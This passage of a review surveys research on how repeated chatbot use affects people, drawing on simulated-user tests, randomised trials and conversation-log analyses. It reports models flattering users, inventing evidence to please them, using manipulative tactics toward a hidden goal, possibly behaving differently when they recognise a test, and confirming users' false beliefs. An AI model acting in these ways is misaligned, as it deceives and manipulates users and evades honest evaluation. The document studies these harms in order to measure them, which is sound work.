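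With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. It was significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 it happened in half of the conversations, because the user became certain of whichever opinion she happened to voice first. A chatbot that invented evidence at random did less harm than one that invented evidence to please her.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. When the chatbot could report only true evidence, false certainty became rarer but still rose with π, because the chatbot could choose which truths to mention. When the user knew that the chatbot might flatter her and estimated how often it did, the rate of false certainty fell much further. The rate stayed above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, then declined because heavy flattery is easy to notice. With both remedies, it was still above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards.

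The risk to the informed user is small, although the title suggests that even a perfectly rational person is in serious danger. Ville's inequality, a standard theorem in probability, implies that her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent confident in the falsehood, averaged over all values of π, is at most 1 in 99. The trusting user fares so much worse because she starts by falsely assuming that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues answer with the fair point that small increases in risk matter when a product has a billion users.

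Chandra and colleagues also argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, it should be no surprise that ordinary people are too. But ordinary people have protections that the model leaves out. The simulated user has no other source of information and never ends the conversation, while a real user can ask a doctor or lose interest and leave. It is also unclear which of the two simulated users real people resemble. In studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some participants who noticed a chatbot's flattery became sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

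### Testing for the behaviour itself

Instead of simulating months of use, testers can look for a warning behaviour in one session. Flattery is the best-studied candidate. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. They also ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to test how such affirmation affects people.

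A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two experiments. In the more realistic one, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either flattering or not. Afterwards, those who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale than the others did. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, by about half a point. They trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The flattering model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may explain part of the effect.

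In the other experiment, 804 people read an invented conflict and one AI reply, and answered as if they were the person involved. The effect on perceived rightness was twice as large, and the effect on willingness to repair was three times as large. The experiments differed in several ways, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about tests in which someone imagines how a user would react.

Manipulation is less straightforward. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm occurs when a model tries to bypass a person's reasoning, for instance by frightening them or making them feel guilty, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt changes what the person believes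 or does in a way that harms them.

To measure the two separately, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition they told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided arguments on cards. Participants stated their views before and after, and could then act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The petitions, charities and products were invented, so nobody came to real harm.

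In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often participants changed their views, signed or donated. In the other subjects, explicit instructions to manipulate led more people to strengthen their existing views about investments and more to change their minds about health supplements, but made no detectable difference on several other measures.

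Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes of belief, while disparaging other people was associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

### From the behaviour to the harm

A red team that counted manipulative tactics would therefore have rated one version of Gemini more than three times as bad as the other, though the two changed people's political views about equally. The count is still worth having if manipulation is wrong in itself, as Akbulut and colleagues hold. But it did not predict the effect on users in the policy conversations, the only ones in which the researchers counted tactics.

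There is much better evidence that flattery affects people, but it covers only the first few minutes after a chat. Cheng and colleagues asked participants about their intentions straight after the chat, and someone who felt no need to apologise then may have apologised the next morning. Flattery causes accumulative harm only if its effect lasts and later sessions add to it.

Multiplying the short-term effect by the number of sessions does not give the long-term effect. If each session lowered willingness to repair by another half point, the average participant would reach the bottom of the scale after about eight sessions, which is hardly plausible. People may get used to flattery and discount it, or they may return to it more often because they enjoy it, as the participants' answers suggest, and ask their friends for advice less. A one-session experiment is compatible with both outcomes.

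Ibrahim and colleagues sensibly propose that researchers first write down the supposed path from a property of the model, through its behaviour, to an effect on the user, and then test that path on people. Once researchers have confirmed the path, developers can test for the behaviour alone, which is quicker and cheaper. On this view, a ten-minute test for flattery could eventually be as useful as a long study, provided that an earlier long study had confirmed how flattery affects users.

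### What a simulation has to assume

Simulated users are the best option for some questions. No ethics board would let researchers expose suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might encourage them, and before release a product has no real users to study. A simulation can also show how the chatbot's behaviour changes over a long history, for example whether it stops challenging a false belief once its memory is full of friendly conversations. Testers can establish this without knowing how a real person would respond, because it is a fact about the product.

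Even this depends on simulated users writing as real ones would. When Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with synthetic participants, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it did with people. They think this is probably because real and synthetic participants converse differently. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not rule this out for ImpactBench.

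Personas also understate how much users differ. In the manipulation study, 22 of 24 statistical comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed different outcomes, so a persona that responds like a typical British user could mislead a developer about Indian users. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that language models playing members of marginalised groups misrepresent those groups and make them seem more uniform than they are.

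Realism ratings are limited evidence that simulated users behave as real users would over time. ImpactBench's reviewers judged 81 per cent of the simulated users they sampled to be somewhat or very realistic. A reviewer can tell whether a message sounds like a teenager's, but not whether a real teenager would have come back for ninety evenings or stopped seeing friends.

The most serious gap is that a simulation cannot reveal a reaction that neither the testers nor the simulator's training data suggested. A simulated user will not start writing at four in the morning unless the test includes a clock and a reason to stay awake, and his sister will not give up calling him unless the testers have included a sister. Testers can add such details once they know they matter, but to learn that, and to replace a guessed likelihood ratio with a measured one, they need trials that follow real users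 for weeks.

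## Randomised trials over days and weeks: what repeated use does to people

In a randomised trial, real people replace the simulated user. Researchers assign participants to groups at random and give each group a different chatbot, or none. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so researchers can attribute later differences between them to the chatbot.

Researchers can vary how strongly a chatbot shows some behaviour, such as warmth or flattery, and how often a person uses it. Red teaming of single conversations can vary the behaviour, but it always covers just one session. In the trials below, people used chatbots for between five days and four weeks, or stopped using them for two weeks. Most of the changes in participants were small, and some did not appear after a single session.

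### Setting the dose

The most detailed trial comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults whose mix of age, gender and race matched the population's talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people from the same pool talked to it in one session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

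The researchers studied what happens when a chatbot behaves as if it wants a relationship with the user. Such a chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, talks about experiences it claims to have had and takes a personal interest in the user. They controlled the strength of this behaviour with a steering vector, which changes the model's internal activations.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues took an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B, and about 16,000 training examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. From these they trained one more list of numbers, the vector v. Adding v to the activations at a middle layer makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely. If the original activations are a,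 the steered model continues with

a + λv,

where λ (lambda) is the dose. Participants got one of five doses, from −1 (the coldest and most formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking).

Users can persuade a chatbot to abandon written instructions, although these would have been simpler than steering. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, even at steering strengths greater than any used in the trial.

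Chance also decided whether participants discussed their own emotional and personal concerns or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

The main comparison is between positive and negative doses, that is, between a warm chatbot and one colder than the ordinary model. In the researchers' tests of 100 models, the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28. The vector also raised the model's score on tests of flattery, from 36.9 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at +1.5, so some of the effects attributed to warmth may be effects of flattery.

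### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues used a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure a person gets from something, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may want to play more and more while enjoying it less.

Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation on scales from 0 to 100. They found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Engagingness ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking models and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. Participants never rated the relationship-seeking models as detectably more helpful.

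The researchers measured wanting by asking participants each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, a feeling the researchers call separation distress. It rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warm models. Over the same weeks, participants felt less understood by the chatbot and less connected to it, and this decline was also faster with the warm models. A friendship usually loses its novelty too, but the friends come to understand each other better over time.

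Most of the rise came in the fourth week, when the conversations were about to end for good, which makes it harder to interpret. People may have become more attached, or they may have agreed more strongly with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" because this time the conversations would not resume.

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. 44 per cent did so, and the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session.

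Engagement, separation distress and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at moderate doses of warmth, around 0.5, and fell at the highest. Kirk and colleagues point out that current models are close to the dose with the largest effects. A red team that tested only an extreme version, expecting it to be the worst case, would have underestimated the effects of current models.

Kirk and colleagues also calculated separate trends for each participant. About 45 per cent came to like the chatbot more and also became sadder at parting, while 18 per cent declined on both measures and 14 per cent liked it more without becoming sadder. The remaining 23 per cent came to like it less but became sadder at parting, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed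 emotional topics with a warm model instead of policy with a cold one.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. Participants fell into the group if one trend rose and the other fell, even slightly. People who liked the chatbot at first also had more room to like it less over time than people who never liked it. The researchers set the timetable, so nobody in the trial could use the chatbot compulsively.

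### No measurable gain in well-being

A growing attachment to something is not necessarily a problem if people want to keep using it because it does them good. Kirk and colleagues therefore measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being before and after the month, and combined the answers into separate scores for emotional and social health. They report differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's scores are spread.

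The difference between people with warm and cold models was 0.00 SD in emotional health (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These null results are informative because the sample was large enough to rule out all but small average effects. The warm models put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

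The topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's warmth. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed their emotions for a month ended up about as well, and those who discussed policy ended up somewhat better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who had the emotional conversations missed a benefit they could have had from something else, rather than being harmed. This reading is tentative because people were not randomly assigned to the four-week trial or the one-session study.

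### What a tester would have seen in session one

The two studies together show how misleading a one-session test would have been. The table's engagement figures come from the first and twentieth sessions of the four-week trial. The other figures under "One session" come from people who had only one session, and most of those figures are from the survey about a month later.

| Outcome | One session | Four weeks of sessions |
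|---|---|---|
| Engagement, warm models minus cold | +11 points | +4 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future, warm minus cold | +1.3 points, not significant | +5.8 points |
| Belief that AI is really conscious, warm minus cold | +0.9 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
| Whether warmth affected who said goodbye | No detectable effect | Yes, with most goodbyes at moderate warmth |
| Emotional health, emotional topics minus policy | No detectable effect | −0.06 SD |

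A tester who saw only the middle column would probably have recommended the warm model, because people found it more engaging and just as helpful, and showed no sign that using it made them want AI companionship. Developers often have similarly limited evidence when they train models on people's preferences in short conversations. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such preferences overestimate how much people will approve of a warm chatbot later.

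The tester would have reached the same conclusion after reading the transcripts, because the researchers found these changes by questioning participants over several weeks. Participants could report harm with a button in every conversation, but they used it only to report technical faults.

The middle column doesn't prove that one session has no effect, because the one-session study was smaller and a result that misses significance may still reflect a small real difference. Most of the answers in that study also came after a month without the chatbot, by which time any effect could have faded, whereas people in the four-week trial answered right after their last conversation.

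### Three weeks of flattery

The one-session experiments on flattery did not show whether its effects last and add up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a three-week trial. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, so that agreeing could do harm.

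At the end of the trial, people who had used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who had used the neutral one. They also had a weaker preference for asking friends and family, rather than the chatbot, for personal advice. Both groups felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, but the gap was 0.13 points with the flattering chatbot and 0.56 with the neutral one.

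Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, or their intellectual humility, meaning their readiness to accept that they might be wrong. Participants also did not come to rate themselves more highly than the average person. The flattering chatbot did change how satisfied people were with their social interactions, but the researchers had labelled this outcome as exploratory in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

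The effects showed little sign of adding up from session to session. Participants' greater willingness to ask the chatbot for advice appeared early and then held steady. Only their feeling that the chatbot understood them grew over the three weeks. That increase was small, and it occurred even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

Some of the change was visible after a single session. In another of their experiments, with 592 people, those who had just talked to the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. The effect was small (0.18 SD) but in the same direction as the later loss of satisfaction. A quick test for flattery would have given a developer fair warning, but the developer could not have learned from it which parts of users' lives would change.

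The early result about blame looks less secure. Cheng and colleagues had found that flattered people thought themselves more in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues tested in a further experiment with 1,099 people whether flattery also made them think worse of the other person in a conflict. After one conversation, flattery had not increased blame or reduced people's ability to see the other side, compared with the neutral chatbot. Both results can be true, since a person may feel justified without blaming anyone else, but together they suggest a narrower effect than the first experiments implied.

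Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice did not respond differently from others on the main outcomes. They conclude that flattery can affect ordinary users, not just a vulnerable few. In a separate experiment, participants tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, so letting users choose a style is unlikely to solve the problem.

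### When the assigned version makes little difference

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, varied whether people typed or spoke and what kinds of topics they discussed. According to the updated version of the paper, these assigned conditions had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

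The trial randomised the kind of chatbot each person got but not how long they used it, so the second result doesn't prove that heavy use harms people. Suppose two women in the trial have the same voice chatbot. One has just moved to a city where she knows nobody, and she talks to it for an hour a day. The other lives with several people and talks to it for five minutes a day. After four weeks the first woman is lonelier, but she was likely to be lonelier anyway. Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but not for a friend who moves away in week two. To find out whether heavy use causes harm, they would have to assign daily usage time at random.

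A smaller contrast between conditions can also produce null results, but even companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends or partners, have had little measurable effect over three weeks. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. Participants did this on 6.6 days out of 7. The researchers found no significant effects on loneliness, social health or relationships. Chatbot users did report a stronger desire to connect socially after one week and after two, which would be unexpected if the chatbot had been replacing human company.

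Personalisation has so far done little to make chatbots more influential. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered the previous conversations, one had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and one had no information about the user. Participants could tell the difference, but the three groups felt equally close to the chatbot and were equally likely to accept suggestions from it that were impossible to carry out.

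In all three groups, participants' sense of closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session over the week, and their ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose by nearly as much. They also revealed more about themselves, and here memory did matter. Akbulut and colleagues counted the personal details in participants' messages, and the count grew faster in the group whose chatbot had memory. That group did not describe its conversations as more intimate than the others did, so a survey alone would have missed this difference.

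After five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Participants in two of the groups had become less comfortable asking people for advice, but those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile had not. The researchers suggest that a chatbot with a profile of its user seems more like a machine and is therefore a poorer substitute for a friend. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

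Akbulut and colleagues attribute most of the shared changes to repeated exposure. They are probably right, but everyone in the trial had five sessions, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison with people who had only one. Ratings might have risen partly because people got used to the questionnaire, or because those who disliked the chatbot dropped out. Kirk and colleagues also found little effect of memory, but in their trial the feeling of being understood declined over four weeks. That feeling may rise over the first five days and decline later, or the results may differ because the trials used different models, topics and questions.

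### Taking the chatbot away

The trials so far gave people a chatbot for a few minutes a day, and many participants already had one. A third of the British adults in the four-week trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. People in the comparison groups could still use ChatGPT on their own, which makes any effect of the added chatbot harder to see.

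In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay some existing users to stop using a chatbot and see what changes. The method comes from research on social media, and it will probably become more common as people who have never used a chatbot become harder to find. It tests the effect of an established habit, whereas giving a chatbot to new users tests the effect of starting.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages, including from their phones. Both groups had to give up AI for some time so that fewer participants would guess what answers the researchers hoped for or drop out in disappointment.

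Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. That is like an average participant moving from the middle of the group to a point where 54 per cent are lonelier. People in the 14-day group also met more people in person and felt more supported. There was no significant effect on emotional state, broader well-being or time spent working.

The result is surprising because work and other practical tasks were the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84 per cent of these people, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversation topics that the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. If that explains the result, a chatbot can make people a little lonelier by answering ordinary questions well, which a red team would not mark as a failure.

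Participants knew they had given up AI, which may have affected the results, since someone who gives up a habit for two weeks may decide to see more people as part of the same effort. In a survey two weeks later, after participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD, larger than during the break. By then, the groups' recorded use of ChatGPT no longer differed significantly. The benefits of the break may take time to develop, or something other than the absence of AI may have caused the difference.

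The 14-day group described their social lives in their own words. In 42 per cent of the responses, they reported little or no change, and in about as many they reported an improvement. People who had had an account longer benefited more, but those who used AI for more hours a day did not. This does not fit well with the idea that heavy use makes people lonely.

The sample also leaves out the people a study of dependence most needs. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone who could not imagine a fortnight without their chatbot would have said no.

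### Limits the trials share

All of these researchers lost participants along the way, as the table shows for the four trials that report comparable figures.

| Trial | Length | What chance decided | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warmth, topic, memory | 91% of those who began |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Flattering, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | 84% with a chatbot, 90% without |
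| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Type of personalisation | 90% of those who began |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 14 days or 1 day without AI | 86% in the 14-day group, 74% in the 1-day group |

Losing a tenth of participants matters little if they leave because they are busy, but a great deal if they leave because the chatbot upset them, since the results then leave out people who were harmed. Most of the researchers compared dropout between groups and found no significant difference, which is reassuring about the comparison but does not show why people left. In the deactivation experiment, however, people in the 14-day group, who could earn $80 for staying off AI, were more likely to finish than people in the one-day group, who could earn $5.71. Zhao and colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for this difference and got similar estimates.

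Participants also know that someone is studying them. They talk to the chatbot at set times, for pay, and may behave better or more seriously than they would alone. More importantly, the timetable prevents some of the harm. Ben's problem was that he talked to a chatbot between two and five in the morning. A trial with ten-minute sessions on weekdays would have prevented this, and its results would have shown only that he enjoyed the conversations.

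Ethics committees rightly make trials safer than ordinary use. Kirk and colleagues gave participants educational material every week and a long debriefing at the end. In a pilot with 119 people before the Google DeepMind trial, the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. The researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this, so the main trial tested a safer chatbot than the pilot had. All the participants in these trials were adults, and no committee would allow researchers to give a chatbot that encourages delusions to people who are prone to them.

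Four weeks is also short, given that the man with the grievance against his former employer lost his friends over four months. Nobody knows whether the small differences in these trials would keep growing, level off or disappear over a year. Kirk and colleagues found that different outcomes can trend in different directions within the same month, so extrapolating would be unwise.

### Why a trial will miss rare harms

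A trial can find no effect on average well-being even if a few people are severely harmed. If one participant in 1,000 got worse by 2 SD, a serious decline, and the rest were unaffected, the average would fall by 0.002 SD. The confidence interval for emotional health in the four-week trial was 50 times as wide as that decrease.

Researchers could count serious outcomes instead of averaging scores, but they would need far more people. Let p₁ be the share of people who suffer the harm without the chatbot and p₂ the share who suffer it with the chatbot. The standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group, or arm, is

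n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80 per cent. The square of their sum is 7.84.

Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of a psychiatric emergency from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000 during the trial. The expression in square brackets is then about 0.00025. The difference between the rates is 0.00005, and its square is 0.0000000025. Dividing 0.00025 by this square gives about 100,000, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 784,000 people in each arm.

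| Rate without the chatbot | Rate with it | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 15 in 100 | 680 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 in 100 | 7,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 784,000 |

In every row, the chatbot raises the risk by half, and a harm that is ten times rarer needs a trial about ten times larger. The four-week trial had roughly 2,000 people. If half of them had been in each arm, the researchers would have expected 0.1 emergencies in one arm and 0.15 in the other, so there would most likely have been none. Zhao and colleagues paid $102.25 to each participant who completed every survey and stayed off AI for two weeks. At that rate, one arm of 784,000 people would cost about $80 million.

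Among 100 million users, however, an extra 0.5 cases per 10,000 would mean 5,000 more people in a psychiatric emergency.

With 1,000 people in each arm, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in average scores of about 0.13 SD, which is enough to detect the effects of flattery on social satisfaction. Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect effects of 0.30 SD or more, so their null results on personalisation do not rule out effects as large as those Ibrahim and colleagues found for flattery.

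Researchers can make a trial of rare harms smaller by recruiting people at high risk, among whom such harms are more common, but these are the people ethics committees most want to protect. Researchers can also measure a common early sign in place of the rare outcome. Separation distress might be such a sign, but nobody has yet shown that people whose distress rises over a month are the ones who later come to serious harm.

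A large developer could find 1.6 million participants more easily than any university. It could randomly assign users to one of two versions of its chatbot and compare the groups over a year, provided it could justify doing so without asking for each user's consent. But its logs would not record which users had gone to hospital.

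## Records of real use: conversation logs and repeated surveys

A developer's logs, however, record how people use a chatbot when no researcher has set a timetable. They would include Ben's conversations at four in the morning, with the time of each message. The logs also cover so many people that even very rare kinds of conversation appear in large numbers. Researchers learn from surveys how people feel, but usually not what they typed. In both cases people choose how much to use a chatbot, so researchers cannot establish cause and effect from either kind of record as they can from a randomised trial.

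### Searching conversations without reading them

People cannot read millions of conversations a day, and most users would not want them to. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, therefore built a system that uses language models to read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how it works.

A model first writes a short summary of each conversation, such as "asks for help with a cover letter", leaving out names and other private details. Clio then converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and a standard algorithm groups the summaries into clusters. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's results, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too few. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster,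 and analysts see only those that pass a final check for private information.

This method has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, but when Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. They also gave Clio 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. But a topic is easier to recognise than a user's growing dependence. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

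Clio's best early result was a large cluster of conversations in which many different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, and no one reviewing single transcripts could have found the pattern. Staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

Clio's minimum cluster size protects privacy, but it also hides rare cases. If a chatbot draws one user in a million into an unusual delusion, that user's conversations will never form a large enough cluster. When Anthropic looks for rule-breaking, it switches off the minimum sizes and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues do not consider Clio useful for finding a single extreme case, and they warn that it cannot prove that a behaviour is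 absent.

Analysts who already know what they are looking for can use a classifier instead. They give a language model a definition, such as "the user cannot function without the chatbot", and the model labels each conversation as fitting it or not.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used classifiers and Clio's clustering to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a chatbot might disempower a user. In reality distortion, the user comes to believe something false. In value judgement distortion, the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong. In action distortion, the user hands over a personal decision, for instance by sending a partner a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

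The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values or does next, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe potential for reality distortion, as when Claude confirmed a user's belief in a government plot, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Anthropic puts the rates at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one of these kinds, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations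 a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

In some conversations, users also appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. About 1 in 2,100 conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. About 1 in 5,600 contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice will never tell it so.

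They may be right, but errors in the ratings could also push these figures up. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but this is a weak test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would miss by more than one level only when the human chose "severe". Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their rates as precise.

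### Change over time and users' ratings

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the topics where that potential was most common, so a shift towards personal topics cannot explain all of the increase.

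Users may now be rating different kinds of conversations, though. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes, the 500 complaints disappear and the disempowering share doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, although no user is worse off. Sharma and colleagues mention this possible explanation, along with new models and users' growing willingness to discuss their troubles, but do not claim to know the cause.

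Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, but it stayed above average when a user had apparently adopted a false belief. A company that relied on complaints to find harm would therefore miss the users whose beliefs had become distorted, and training a model on approval might make the problem worse.

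### From conversations to users

Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so the study, though large, has the same unit of analysis as much red teaming. The man with the grievance against his former employer could appear in the data as a hundred separate conversations, each rated "mild" or "none".

The rate per conversation also says little about the rate per user. Suppose that everyone has 300 conversations a year and 1 in 1,300 is severe. If the severe conversations are scattered at random, the share of users who have at least one during the year is

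1 − (1 − 1/1,300)³⁰⁰ ≈ 21 per cent.

If the severe conversations all come from people whose every conversation is severe, the share of users affected is 1 in 1,300, or 0.08 per cent. The true share must lie between that and a fifth of users, and finding it requires linking conversations by user.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) linked each user's conversations. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. Five broad classifiers looked for themes such as loneliness and dependence. When one of them detected its theme, narrower classifiers checked for particular signs, such as the chatbot calling the user "honey". The system stored the labels with an internal user number, and no person read the conversations.

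The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice feature with its heaviest users, defined as anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 on at least one day of the study. Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, while a small group had a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over all conversations would have hidden this group.

Phang and colleagues also received survey answers from 4,076 of these users. The heavy users were only slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and only a minority of each group did. However, the survey appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, while the voice feature was at first available only on phones, so people who talked to ChatGPT but never opened the website could not have answered.

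### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of users active in a given week who show signs of a mental health emergency or of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, according to a press report that Sharma and colleagues cite, so the shares convert into numbers of people as follows.

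| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The figures also describe the state people seemed to be in, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Some of the 560,000 may have been ill before they started using ChatGPT, and some may have received good advice from it. To estimate ChatGPT's contribution, researchers would need to know how common the same signs are among similar people who do not use it.

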